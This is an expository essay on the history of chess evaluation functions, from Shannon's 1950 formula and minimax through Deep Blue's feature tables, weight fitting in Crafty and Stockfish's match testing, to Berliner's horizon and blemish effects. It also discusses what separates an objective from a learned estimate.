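# Chess evaluation functions and the choice between hand-specified and learned objectives

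## How a chess program chooses a move, and what its objective is

A chess program, or engine, takes a position and returns a move. It usually has two parts. The *search* looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The *evaluation function* scores the positions where the search stops, as an estimate of how the game will end. For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote evaluation functions by hand. They chose the *features* that seemed to matter, such as an extra knight or a weak pawn, and gave each one a *weight*, the number of points it adds to the score. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an evaluation function of this kind. Between 2017 and 2024, the strongest programs replaced these formulas with trained neural networks.

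This history bears on whether designers of other AI systems should write down what a system is to achieve or have the system learn it from data. The *objective* of a chess program, the thing it is meant to achieve, is the result of the game. The rules of chess settle what counts as a win, so no engine had to learn that. The networks took over estimating who will win, which makes chess a less clear case for learning objectives than it first appears. The difference between the objective and the estimate is easiest to see by starting with an evaluation that requires no estimation.

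### Why a perfect evaluation needs only three values

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules bring every game to an end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, which laid out the design most later programs followed, Shannon (1950) used game theory to conclude that every position therefore belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both sides can force at least a draw. A perfect evaluation function would assign these classes the values +1, −1 and 0. A program with this function would need to look only one move ahead, as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* points out. It would evaluate the position after each legal move and play a move with the best value.

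Some games do have a function like this. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 give 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column.

Nobody knows a comparable rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that one exists. A machine also can't calculate every line of play to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A table listing the right move for every position would need about 10^43 entries.

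Modern programs have exact tables for endings with very few pieces, but have to estimate everywhere else. When Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest in the world, finds a forced route to a win in these tables, it replaces its estimate with a score of 200 pawns minus a hundredth of a pawn for each half-move (a move by one side) needed to get there. A score of 199.50 means the known win is 50 half-moves away.

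Shannon thought an estimate should take many values, even though the exact function takes only three, for a win, draw or loss. For perfect players, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate on the next move. Shannon joked that two such players would sit down, survey the pieces, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. Players who make mistakes, however, win more easily when they are a queen ahead than when they are a pawn ahead. The intermediate scores therefore reflect how likely a fallible player is to convert an advantage into a win, which the exact function leaves out.

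### Minimax

Shannon proposed that a program with an approximate evaluation choose its move by assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose that positive scores favour White, and that White has three moves and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +2 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, +7 | −7 |
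| C | −6, 0, +5 | −6 |

(The lowest scores are the ones in Shannon's own diagram. The other six are made up.) Move B leads to the best position in the table and has the best average, but Black will not go along with that: Black will choose the reply worth −7. Move A guarantees at least +1, so White plays A. In symbols, if $P_{ij}$ is the position after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$, White chooses the move that attains

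$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

where $f$ is the evaluation. Looking further ahead means adding more layers of max and min in alternation. Programmers call the procedure *minimax*.

The program doesn't have to score every reply in the table. Once it has calculated that A guarantees +1 and that one reply to B leads to −7, it can skip Black's other two replies to B, because B can score no higher than −7. This is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and it never changes the score of the best move.

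Even so, the tree grows quickly. Searching three moves by each side already means examining about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at the microsecond per position that Shannon optimistically assumed. He therefore preferred a program that follows only the more forceful moves to any depth. Current engines are also very selective. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 follows on average about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It therefore searches some 640 million positions, whereas a full tree with 30 moves at each step would have about 10^74. Its developers acknowledge that this selectivity makes it overlook some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth.

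### Settling captures before scoring

Stopping the search at a fixed depth can produce misleading scores. Suppose the material is level and the last move in a line is White's queen taking Black's queen. If the program scores the position there, it counts White as a queen ahead, worth about nine pawns, even though Black recaptures one half-move later and the material is level again.

Shannon concluded that an evaluation of this type only makes sense in *quiescent* positions, those with no exchange in progress. He proposed a second function, $g(P)$, that equals 1 while a position is unsettled, for instance when a piece is attacked by a less valuable one, when a piece has more attackers than defenders, or when certain checks exist. The program would follow each line until $g$ dropped to 0, searching at least two moves deep but no more than about ten.

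Later programs achieved the same result more efficiently. *Quiescence Searching*, part of an online text on computer chess, describes how the side to move at the end of a line can either accept the current score or try to improve it with a capture, a pawn promotion or perhaps a check. Suppose the score is 0 and the only possible capture is queen takes a defended pawn, which wins one point and then loses nine. A program that had to capture would score the position at −8, but one that can accept the current score keeps the 0. That is correct, because the rules of chess don't require a player to make a bad capture.

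Shannon also used settled positions to divide the work between the program's search and its evaluation. The search was to handle forks, discovered checks and other tactics, while the evaluation was to cover advantages that last longer than the lines the program can calculate.

### Shannon's formula

The evaluation in the 1950 paper is short enough to give in full:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f = {}& 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P \\
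& - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

$\Delta$ means White's count minus Black's, so $\Delta Q$ is +1 when White has one more queen than Black. $K, Q, R, B, N$ and $P$ are the kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file, or column), backward (left behind by its neighbours, with no pawn able to support its advance) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). The Chess Programming Wiki's version of the formula defines $S$ as "blocked" pawns, but the paper defines it as backward pawns. $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves available.

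Take a position in which White is a knight up and two pawns down, has one more isolated pawn than Black, and has six more legal moves. Everything else is equal. The knight gives +3, the pawns −2, the isolated pawn −0.5, and the extra moves 6 × 0.1 = +0.6:

$$3 - 2 - 0.5 + 0.6 = +1.1$$

White is better by a little more than a pawn. If White instead had six fewer legal moves than Black and nothing else changed, the total would be −0.1, slightly favouring Black. The change comes entirely from the weight of 0.1 per legal move, which Shannon called a rough estimate. The piece values were at least common wisdom among chess players, though Shannon gave even those only "a kind of statistical validity". He offered the whole formula as an illustration. In the paper's appendix he listed many more features and wrote that some experimental procedure should settle their relative values.

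The first term encodes the objective itself as a very large weight, while the other terms estimate who is likely to win. Neither player is ever a king ahead in chess, but the formula treats checkmate as the loss of the king. Shannon set the king's value at 200 so that this loss would outweigh everything else together. Nine queens plus the original rooks, bishops and knights total only 103. If the king were worth 8, a program following this formula would accept checkmate in return for a queen, because the exchange would score as a one-point gain.

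In Shannon's formula, a score of +1.1 means only an advantage equivalent to 1.1 pawns. Stockfish also used the pawn as its unit for years, until its neural network's scores had drifted too far from a count of material. Its developers then rescaled the scores so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. They estimated that chance from games between equally strong copies of the program, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. The chance depends on who is playing, so the same score would mean a much better chance against a weak opponent.

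### The objective, the evaluation, the training target and the acceptance test

People can take any of four things to be a chess program's objective, and much imprecise discussion of learned chess comes from confusing them.

The *objective* is the result of the game under the rules. Shannon's paper design had the same objective as the engines of 2026.

The *evaluation* is the estimate that the search uses, often millions of times for a single move. Designers can change it a great deal without changing the objective, which is to win. Shannon noted that putting high values on positional weaknesses produces a positional player, and that examining forced lines more intensively produces a combination player.

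The *training target* is the quantity that a fitting procedure makes the evaluation match. Shannon's formula had none, because he chose the weights himself. He did suggest that a higher-level program might vary the terms and keep whatever gave the greatest percentage of wins, but he thought the methods known at the time were impractical. A modern engine does have a training target, but it need not be the result of the game. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Its target was the score that a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, gave each position.

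The *acceptance test* decides whether a new version replaces the old one. In chess it consists of match games, and the unit is *Elo*, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score of a match. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In the usual formula, a player who leads by $D$ points has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, which is also the figure in the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation.

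An Elo difference can also be calculated from a match score. In 2020 Stockfish's developers played a version with a small neural network against the version with the handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network version won 24,193 of 60,000 fast games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. It scored 63.0%, which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 Elo, with a margin of error of about 2. In a second match, with twice the time and eight processor threads for each side, its losses fell from 14% to 7% of games and its draws rose from 45% to 61%, but its lead was similar, at 89.5 Elo. Very different distributions of results can give nearly the same Elo difference, and the figure holds only for the opponents, time limits and openings that produced it.

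Small improvements take a lot of games to detect. According to Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, a change must first pass at 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and then again at 60 seconds plus 0.6. New networks go through the same two stages. Each test runs until the results favour one of two hypotheses about the change by about 19 to 1, so the number of games isn't fixed beforehand. The testing system uses a normalised form of Elo for the hypotheses, which, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, keeps the expected length of a test from depending on the draw rate or the choice of openings. In the guide's example, a developer wanted to delete one small term from the code that scales the network's score, and it took 38,008 short games and 91,232 longer ones to establish that the deletion did no harm.

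The match games test the whole program, including its search and speed, whereas the training target concerns only the evaluation, so a change can easily do well on one and not the other. A new network might match Leela's scores more closely and still fail the test because it takes longer to compute, so the program searches fewer positions. A change that makes the program 1% faster without changing any scores has about an 85% chance of passing.

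The acceptance test is the closest of the three to the objective, because a match score is an average of game results. It is still not the objective itself, because the games are only a sample, mostly very fast ones against the program's previous version.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, calls the first two items *reward* and *value*. The reward is the number the system is trained to maximise. The value of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from there on, given how it will play. For chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The value of a position is then the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a position that leads to 50% wins, 45% draws and 5% losses has a value of 0.45. If both sides played perfectly,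 every value would be +1, 0 or −1, and the value function would be Shannon's perfect evaluation.

The objective corresponds to the reward, and the evaluation corresponds to the value function. The evaluation can count a knight as three points because an extra knight tends to help a player win, but a search that finds a forced mate will still give the knight up. If the reward also included those three points, winning knights would become part of the goal, and a system trained on that reward might learn to collect pieces and lose the game.

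The distinction between the evaluation and the objective blurs during play. A search that cannot reach the end of the game can only maximise the evaluation at its furthest positions, whether or not that evaluation is accurate. During that search, the evaluation stands in for the goal, but it is still an estimate, which developers can check against actual results and replace when it does badly. In 2024 Stockfish's developers removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation and left the scoring of positions to neural networks, but the objective stayed the same, with a win counting one point and a draw half.

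## The features engineers counted and the weights they gave them

Anyone who wanted to build a real program from Shannon's formula still had to decide what else to count and how much each feature was worth. Chess players could help a great deal with choosing features but less with weighting them, because chess manuals recommend putting a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it) without giving the file's value in hundredths of a pawn.

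### Features from chess books and game records

Any club player of 1950 would have recognised most of the features in Shannon's appendix. Eliot Slater, a British psychiatrist, thought there were too many. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), he counted fifteen and proposed replacing them with three: material, pawn structure and mobility. He saw no easy way to put pawn structure on a single scale, so he tested mobility on a few hundred master games.

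Slater first tracked the number of legal moves through 78 games that one side had won by move 40. The number rose as the players developed their pieces and fell as they exchanged them, while the eventual winner's lead in legal moves kept growing. He then gave each kind of position a value $f$, the share of such games that White won minus the share that Black won.

An extra pawn at move 20 gave +0.27 if White had it and −0.21 if Black did. But only 98 of 350 games showed any material advantage by then, so a program that counted nothing else would usually have had no guidance. In 380 games, including all those still level in material at move 20, the value roughly followed a straight line,

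$$f = 0.086 + 1.658\,M$$

where $M$ is White's advantage in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1.

These numbers allow a rough check on Shannon's guess that each legal move is worth a tenth of a pawn. If $M$ is the difference between the two sides' legal moves divided by their total, then 33 moves against 27 gives an $M$ of 0.1, which adds about 0.17 to the value. A pawn adds about 0.24, the average of Slater's two figures. The six extra moves are therefore worth about 0.7 of a pawn, or 0.12 each, which is close to Shannon's guess.

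Mobility was still a weak predictor of individual games. If confusing a win with a draw counts as one point of error and confusing a win with a loss counts as two, random guessing produced 89 points per hundred games. Ranking the games by mobility reduced the error to 63 points, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater doubted that anyone could do much better, because players throw away won positions. In the tournament games that the world champion Alexander Alekhine had annotated, such mistakes alone accounted for about 40 points per hundred games.

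The correlation also doesn't show that mobility causes wins, because a player who is winning for some other reason will tend to have more moves too. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, a later article on positional evaluation, accepts that every common definition of mobility correlates with winning but disputes that mobility is fundamental.

Hartmann (1987) applied a similar method to 62,965 positions from grandmaster games. He measured ten "notions", some already common in evaluation functions, and compared their average values for the eventual winners and losers. According to *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, by Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, this work showed that material mattered most, that all the other notions together contributed about as much to winning as material alone, and that a lead of 1.5 pawns was decisive.

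That half-and-half split is easy to overinterpret, because Hartmann himself warned in 1987 that the method shows whether a notion is relevant but gives no reliable information about its relative importance. This is partly because the notions overlap. Slater had found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space, so a comparison of averages can easily count the same advantage twice.

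### Features from lost games

Statistics of this kind can only test an idea that someone has already had. The Deep Blue team found many of its new features by watching the machine play badly against strong players.

Before the 1996 match with Kasparov, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat a small version of Deep Blue 2–0. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu write in *Deep Blue* (2001) that this result went a long way towards convincing them to hire him as a consultant. Kasparov then won the match 4–2. The team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation, increasing the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Several of the additions addressed specific problems seen in the Kasparov games and in test games against Benjamin.

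*What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters (1997)*, a New York Times report, describes how Benjamin played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with its weaknesses, and how the programmer Joe Hoane translated the notes into code. Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the group would sit with the grandmasters and try to articulate what a weakness was. They could name some weaknesses but not fix them, because part of the program was hardwired into the chips.

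Putting a judgement into words was often the hard part. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, told the New York Times about a position in which both sides had equal material and controlled the same number of squares. The grandmaster Walter Browne said White was winning because White controlled more space. When Friedel pointed out that the counts were the same, Browne replied that some of the squares didn't count. Two years later the former world champion Max Euwe gave the same verdict and explanation. Neither offered a rule for telling which squares mattered. The Deep Blue team tried to get around the problem by adapting a program that finds similarities between genetic sequences, so that the machine could recognise positions resembling old grandmaster games. They gave up because they couldn't define "similar" when moving one piece by one square can completely change the position.

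Chess books had another gap because they were written for people. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, observed that chess computers optimise exactly what their programmers tell them to, which sometimes produces play that no human would consider. Correcting it takes chess knowledge that no book contains. Benjamin found, for example, that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early whenever the exchange could open a file for a rook. The evaluation gave points for a rook on an open file but none for a rook behind a pawn that could open it, so the score rose sharply as soon as the pawns were exchanged. Benjamin concluded that the rook should earn points before the file opens.

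### Eight thousand patterns on a chip

Campbell and colleagues list how many groups of features each machine in the family had:

| Machine | First played | Positions per second | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue (1996) | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 1997 | 100 to 200 million | 38 |

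The speeds went up along with the knowledge, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from either.

Deep Blue largely avoided the usual trade-off between a more detailed evaluation and a faster search. A single chip did work on each position that would have taken a general-purpose computer up to 40,000 instructions, and the time it took did not depend on how many features had nonzero weights. However, nobody could add a feature without making a new chip. This had already been a problem with Deep Thought 2, whose hardware could not detect bishops of opposite colours, which make an ending much more likely to be drawn. The software patch for this slowed the whole machine down.

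The 1997 evaluation was essentially a sum of feature values. The chip first computed a fast score in a single clock cycle from the large, simple terms, mainly the values of the pieces adjusted for the squares they stood on. If that score wasn't accurate enough, a slower stage scanned the board one file at a time for features such as pins, weak pawns, trapped pieces and king safety. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slower stage.

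The team could set 54 registers and 8,096 table entries, for a total of 8,150 parameters. A few were for situations that cannot occur, such as pawns on the first rank. A separate program generated the values before each search, using rules that tied related values together and took account of the position on the board. Some values stayed fixed during the search, even if an exchange of queens along the way made them inappropriate. Others, including those for king safety and passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn in their way), changed with the material left on the board.

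### How the chip scored a rook on a file

Shannon's list treated a rook on an open file as a single feature. Deep Blue had a table of 192 entries for each side. For every file, the chip built an index from five facts and looked up the entry:

| Part of the index | Bits | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Unopposed | 1 | 0 if an enemy pawn is on the file, 1 if not |
| Blockage | 2 | 0 to 3, for four kinds of obstacle |
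| Semi-open | 1 | 0 if a friendly pawn is on the file, 1 if not |
| Rook count | 2 | 0, 1 or 2 friendly rooks not behind their own pawns |
| Centrality | 2 | 0 for the files at the edge (a and h), up to 3 for the two in the middle (d and e) |

Eight bits can distinguish 256 cases, but the rook count uses only three of its four possible values, so there are only 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 cases.

The meaning of the blockage bits depends on whether the file has an enemy pawn. If it has none, 0 means the rook can safely reach one of the last two ranks, and 1 means a bishop or knight guarded by a pawn blocks the way. A value of 2 means enemy bishops or knights guard the last two ranks, and 3 means other enemy pieces guard them. If there is an enemy pawn, the bits describe how solid it is: 0 means it is unprotected, 1 means a bishop or knight guarded by a pawn shields it, 2 means a bishop or knight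 protects it, and 3 means another pawn protects it. The team called this last case "granite".

Each entry holds ten bits. Six give the base value, which goes straight into the score. The other four encode two king-safety multipliers, one for when the players have castled on the same side and one for when they have castled on opposite sides. Each multiplier can be 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5, and the chip applies it only if the file is next to the enemy king.

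A white rook on a d-file with no pawns, free to advance to the seventh rank, has an index whose five parts are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 3. If the kings have castled on opposite sides, Black's king is on the neighbouring c-file, the base value is 20 points and the multiplier is 1.5 (both numbers are made up), the rook adds 20 points directly and another 30 to the king-safety calculation. The chip then scales king safety by the material on the board, so the 30 points may count in full while most of the pieces remain and for almost nothing in an ending. This scaling also gives the side with the less safe king a reason to exchange pieces.

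Benjamin's observation about premature exchanges led to another rule. If the pawn in front of a rook can capture an enemy pawn, the chip treats it as half-transparent and gives the rook about half the value it would have on the unblocked file. Opening the file then gains only the other half, so the search delays the exchange if waiting is worth more than that.

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue advanced a pawn to a4 on move 19, from where it could capture Black's pawn on b5. It placed both rooks behind the a4 pawn and waited until move 36 to capture, which opened the file for them. Kasparov resigned nine moves later. Campbell and colleagues call the half-transparent pawn critically important in this game, but they don't report what the machine would have played without this feature, so this is the builders' interpretation of one game. Kasparov's decision to resign also contributed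 to the win. The Independent reported that week that he had resigned in a drawn position, though the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only possibly drawn.

### Features that needed more context

The detail in the rooks-on-files table also came from software. The team suspected that some features of the 1996 machine were "noisy", meaning that the exact weight made little difference. They ran a hill-climbing procedure on selected features, changing a weight in small steps and keeping the changes that helped. Where the weights did not settle on a value, someone examined the feature by hand.

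A weight can fail to settle even when the feature matters. If a rook on an open file is very useful in some positions and useless in others, a higher weight improves the evaluation of the first group and worsens that of the second. No single weight suits both, so the feature has to be split to distinguish the cases. The team redesigned piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files after this analysis. They present the need for context as a hypothesis, and they changed so much else between the two matches that the 1997 result hardly tests it. A later program, described below, provides a clearer example.

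### Weights as exchange rates

Once the features are fixed, the weights determine which trades the program will make. Crafty, an open-source program by Robert Hyatt of the University of Alabama, counts in hundredths of a pawn. In the version that Gomboc and colleagues used, a bishop and a knight were worth 300 each, a rook on an open file 24, a rook on the seventh rank 30, and a rook behind a passed pawn 40. The three rook bonuses add up to 94, slightly less than the 100 for a pawn, so Crafty would give up all three for one pawn, other things being equal. A player who thinks this is a bad trade disagrees with the weights, but may still agree that every feature is good to have.

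Programmers usually settled such disagreements by hand. They watched their program play for years, changed a weight when something looked wrong, and played more games to see whether it helped. Hsu made the weights of Deep Blue's positional features adjustable from software so that the team could respond to weaknesses during a match. Campbell told Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the team had been very conservative in 1996 about changing the program because there was no time to test a change thoroughly. In 1997 they did change weights between games.

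The team's practice matches were far too short to check individual weights. A single chip won all ten of its games against two leading commercial programs, and over 40 games the chips dropped only two points. These results are good evidence of a large gap in strength, but almost no evidence of whether a rook on the seventh rank should get 30 points or 35. The team set most of the weights by hand and refitted only one group, those for the pawns sheltering the king, by comparison with expert moves. They considered the tuning far from complete even after the match.

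### Minimax needs only the order of positions

Gomboc and colleagues wanted a way to judge weights without playing so many games. They noted that a minimax search uses only which of two positions scores higher, not by how much. In the example from the previous section, White's three moves had guaranteed scores of +1, −7 and −6. Cubing all the scores in that table turns these into +1, −343 and −216, and White still plays the first move. Any transformation that preserves the order of all positions leaves the choice of move unchanged. Measurement theory calls such scores *ordinal*, like the answers "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" in a survey.

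This freedom applies to the total score, not to individual weights. Doubling every weight leaves the order of positions unchanged, but doubling only the knight's weight changes how many pawns a knight is worth, and so changes the order. The paper acknowledges a problem with relying on order alone. Programs add and subtract terms to get the total, and many search shortcuts depend on the size of a difference, such as skipping a line that is too far behind to matter. The paper argues that these shortcuts are approximate anyway, with thresholds found by trial, and that scores between −2 and +2 pawns, where most games are decided, behave almost like a scale with equal intervals. Programs for games with dice must average scores, so they need more than the order.

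If only the order matters, a good evaluation is one that puts positions in the right order. The paper measures this with Kendall's tau, a standard statistic. Take every possible pair of positions and let $S^+$ be the number of pairs that the program and a human expert rank the same way, and $S^-$ the number they rank in opposite ways. For $m$ positions,

$$\tau = \frac{S^+ - S^-}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Suppose an expert ranks four positions from worst to best for White, and the program scores them −2.0, +0.3, +0.1 and +1.5. The program misorders only one of the six pairs, the middle two positions, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

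The human assessments came from 649,698 positions in *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which strong players label positions on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Crafty first searched these positions to different depths. Tau rose at every step, from 0.21 at one half-move to 0.64 at ten. Deeper search was already known to improve play, so this gave some reason to think that tau tracks the quality of a program's judgement.

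### Fitting eleven of Crafty's weights

The main experiment adjusted eleven numbers in Crafty's evaluation. Five were the weights for bishops, knights and rooks quoted above. The other six were scaling factors for groups of terms, such as king safety, passed pawns and blocked pawns. In each round, a program raised and lowered each number slightly, measured tau on about 32,000 positions each time, and shifted the number in the direction that looked better.

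The authors deliberately began with bad values, setting all eleven to 50. A bishop was thus worth half a pawn. At intervals they played the fitted version against the original in 400-game matches:

| Round | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 | 384 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12 | 31 | 357 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 76 | 128 | 196 | 35.0% |
| 300 | 128 | 152 | 120 | 51.0% |
| 400 | 129 | 143 | 128 | 50.1% |
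| 500 | 107 | 143 | 150 | 44.6% |
| 600 | 119 | 158 | 123 | 49.5% |

By round 300 the fitted weights performed about as well as those Hyatt had tuned by hand over years of games against grandmasters. However, a 400-game match has a margin of error of about four percentage points, or 27 Elo, so a moderate difference in either direction could have gone undetected. Much of the recovery also came from the bishop and knight values returning to about 285, and the value of a bishop was hardly in doubt. The fitting used features Crafty already had and left the rest of its evaluation unchanged.

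A second run started from Crafty's own weights and made the program worse. The factor for king safety rose to almost four times its normal value, while a related factor fell so far that the evaluation gave great weight to the safety of the program's own king and none to the safety of the opponent's. After 125 rounds, this version scored 34% in a 60-game match. The paper attributes the problem to the mix of positions. The data contained 154,902 positions with a decisive advantage for White but only 37,980 in which Black stood slightly better, so the fitting could raise tau while becoming less accurate on the rarer kinds.

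With equal numbers of each kind, the strange king-safety values disappeared. Play stayed roughly level with the original for 3,200 rounds. The average score in the sixteen short matches the paper reports after the start of this run was 47.7%, slightly below even, though the gap is just small enough to be due to chance.

The bonus for a rook behind a passed pawn fell well below Hyatt's 40, although players regard this feature as important. The authors suspect that the feature is too broad. The rook's placement helps slightly in many positions and is a key advantage in a few, so a single weight has to cover both cases. They suggest a small general bonus plus a second feature for the special cases, as the Deep Blue team had done for its noisy features.

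The factor for blocked pawns also fell, for a different reason. Hyatt had penalised blocked positions because people handle them better than computers do, and his program played mostly against people on the internet. The annotators of *Chess Informant* had no reason to rate such positions lower. Hyatt's weight was partly a judgement about the opponent, and comparison with expert assessments removes that judgement. Gomboc and colleagues would rather have accepted some losses and added features so that the program could learn to handle blocked positions. Hyatt preferred to spend his time on the search, and the penalty worked for his purposes.

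### Stockfish and the test by playing

Stockfish took the hand-written approach furthest in public. Stockfish 11, released in 2020, was the last version before neural networks entered its evaluation. Its source code has terms for material, piece placement, pawn structure, mobility, threats, passed pawns, king safety and space. Most of them carry two weights, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the program blends the two totals according to the pieces left:

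$$v = p\,m + (1-p)\,s\,e$$

Here $m$ is the middlegame score, $e$ is the endgame score, and $p$ runs from 1 with most pieces on the board to 0 in a bare ending. The factor $s$ shrinks the endgame score in endings that often end in draws, such as those with bishops of opposite colours. To use made-up values, if a rook's file is worth 40 points in the middlegame and 20 in the endgame, it counts for 25 when $p$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 1.

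Several terms had long been more than simple counts. The middlegame penalty for an endangered king grew with the square of a danger score, so doubling the score quadrupled the penalty. Shannon and Slater had measured mobility by the number of legal moves, but the count now left out some squares, including those guarded by enemy pawns, where a piece is usually lost. This exclusion provides at least part of a rule for identifying Browne's squares that don't count.

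Stockfish's developers decided on such details by playing games. Since 2013, volunteers have lent computer time to Fishtest, the project's testing system, which runs the two-stage matches described in the previous section. Each result shifts the odds between two hypotheses, for example that a change adds no Elo and that it adds 2. In a simplified version without draws, a win is about 0.6% more likely under the second hypothesis than under the first, and a loss about 0.6% less likely, so the system multiplies the odds by 1.006 for each win and by 0.994 for each loss. It accepts the change when the odds reach 19 to 1, which takes over 500 more wins than losses.

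The number of games had to be so large because a gain of 2 Elo raises the expected score by only 0.3 percentage points. If 60% of games end in draws, it takes about 48,000 games for a gain of that size to be two standard errors above zero. The Deep Blue team, with a handful of grandmaster games and 40 against other programs, could not have detected it, and neither could Gomboc and colleagues with their 400-game matches.

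With Fishtest, developers no longer had to persuade anyone that a feature made sense as chess. They kept even odd-looking numbers if they won games, and rejected plausible ideas that gained nothing. Because Fishtest compares one proposed change with the current program, a feature that would help only in combination with another can fail when a developer tries it alone. Somebody also has to think of a feature before Fishtest can measure it.

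## How search exploits errors in a hand-written evaluation

A formula that is accurate for most positions can still cause a program to lose games, because the program plays towards the highest-scoring position it can reach, and a position can score highly either because it is good or because the formula overrates it. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied the resulting mistakes in the 1970s. He named three of them: the horizon effect, the blemish effect and the suicide construction.

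### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth does not examine positions beyond it, so a program that is about to lose a piece can sometimes play delaying moves that push the loss past the end of the search. These moves raise the score even though the program will still lose the piece. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the *horizon effect* and attributed it to an interaction between the evaluation and the rules for stopping the search.

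*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives Berliner's standard example in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by pushing another pawn to c4. A program that searches three half-moves and then plays out any captures calculates that the retreat loses the bishop.

The program also considers pushing its pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three half-moves. Black can still trap the bishop with c4, but the quiescence search leaves that move out because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the line as the loss of one pawn and plays it. On the next move the threat is still there, and the program can hide it from the search again by giving up a rook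 for a bishop. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) reports seeing programs do this five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Some programs of the time searched each promising new line two half-moves deeper to see whether the gain lasted. This extra search exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but not threats that take two.

People could also provoke the mistake. In 1983 Friedel played White in a losing position against a popular chess computer, the CC Sensory 9. The machine's knight was stuck in the corner and White could take it at once, but the machine's king would then have advanced and won the game with its pawns. Friedel moved the white king away instead. The machine's search now reached the loss of the knight, so the machine gave up a pawn to delay that loss, and later gave up another, which was enough for Friedel to draw.

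The same cause can make a program take a gain too early, which Berliner called the positive horizon effect. In one of his positions, White can open a file at any time and should put a rook on it first. A search of three half-moves instead selects an immediate pawn exchange followed by the rook move, because that line ends with White in control of an open file. Black contests the file on the next move, and the advantage is gone. More than twenty years later, Deep Blue made a similar mistake by exchanging pawns prematurely, which led its team to the half-transparent pawn.

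In another position White can push a passed pawn and win a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves would force the pawn through to become a queen, but that takes more than three half-moves, so the program takes the knight. This time the gain is real, but much smaller than it could have been. Berliner thought that programs needed more knowledge to handle such cases and that blaming the search was usually unfair.

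He also concluded, wrongly, in 1973 that programs of this general design could never reach master level. Deep Blue, which still stopped its search and applied a formula, beat the world champion 24 years later. A deeper search still has a horizon, but fewer threats take long enough to fall beyond it.

### The blemish effect

Suppose an evaluation function rewards a king in the corner during the middlegame and in the centre during the endgame, and defines the endgame as any position with less than a set amount of material. One exchange can then turn a well-placed king into a badly placed one. In *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, Berliner (1979) used the term *blemish effect* for what happens when a small change in a feature makes the score jump. A program that controls the feature will rush to make the change if the jump is favourable and delay it as long as possible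 if it isn't.

*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) illustrates this with a chess position where the players can exchange rooks. White's king is in a corner and Black's is in the centre. As long as the formula classes the position as a middlegame, it rates White's king as safe and Black's as exposed. After one more exchange, it classes the position as an endgame and rates Black's king as better placed.

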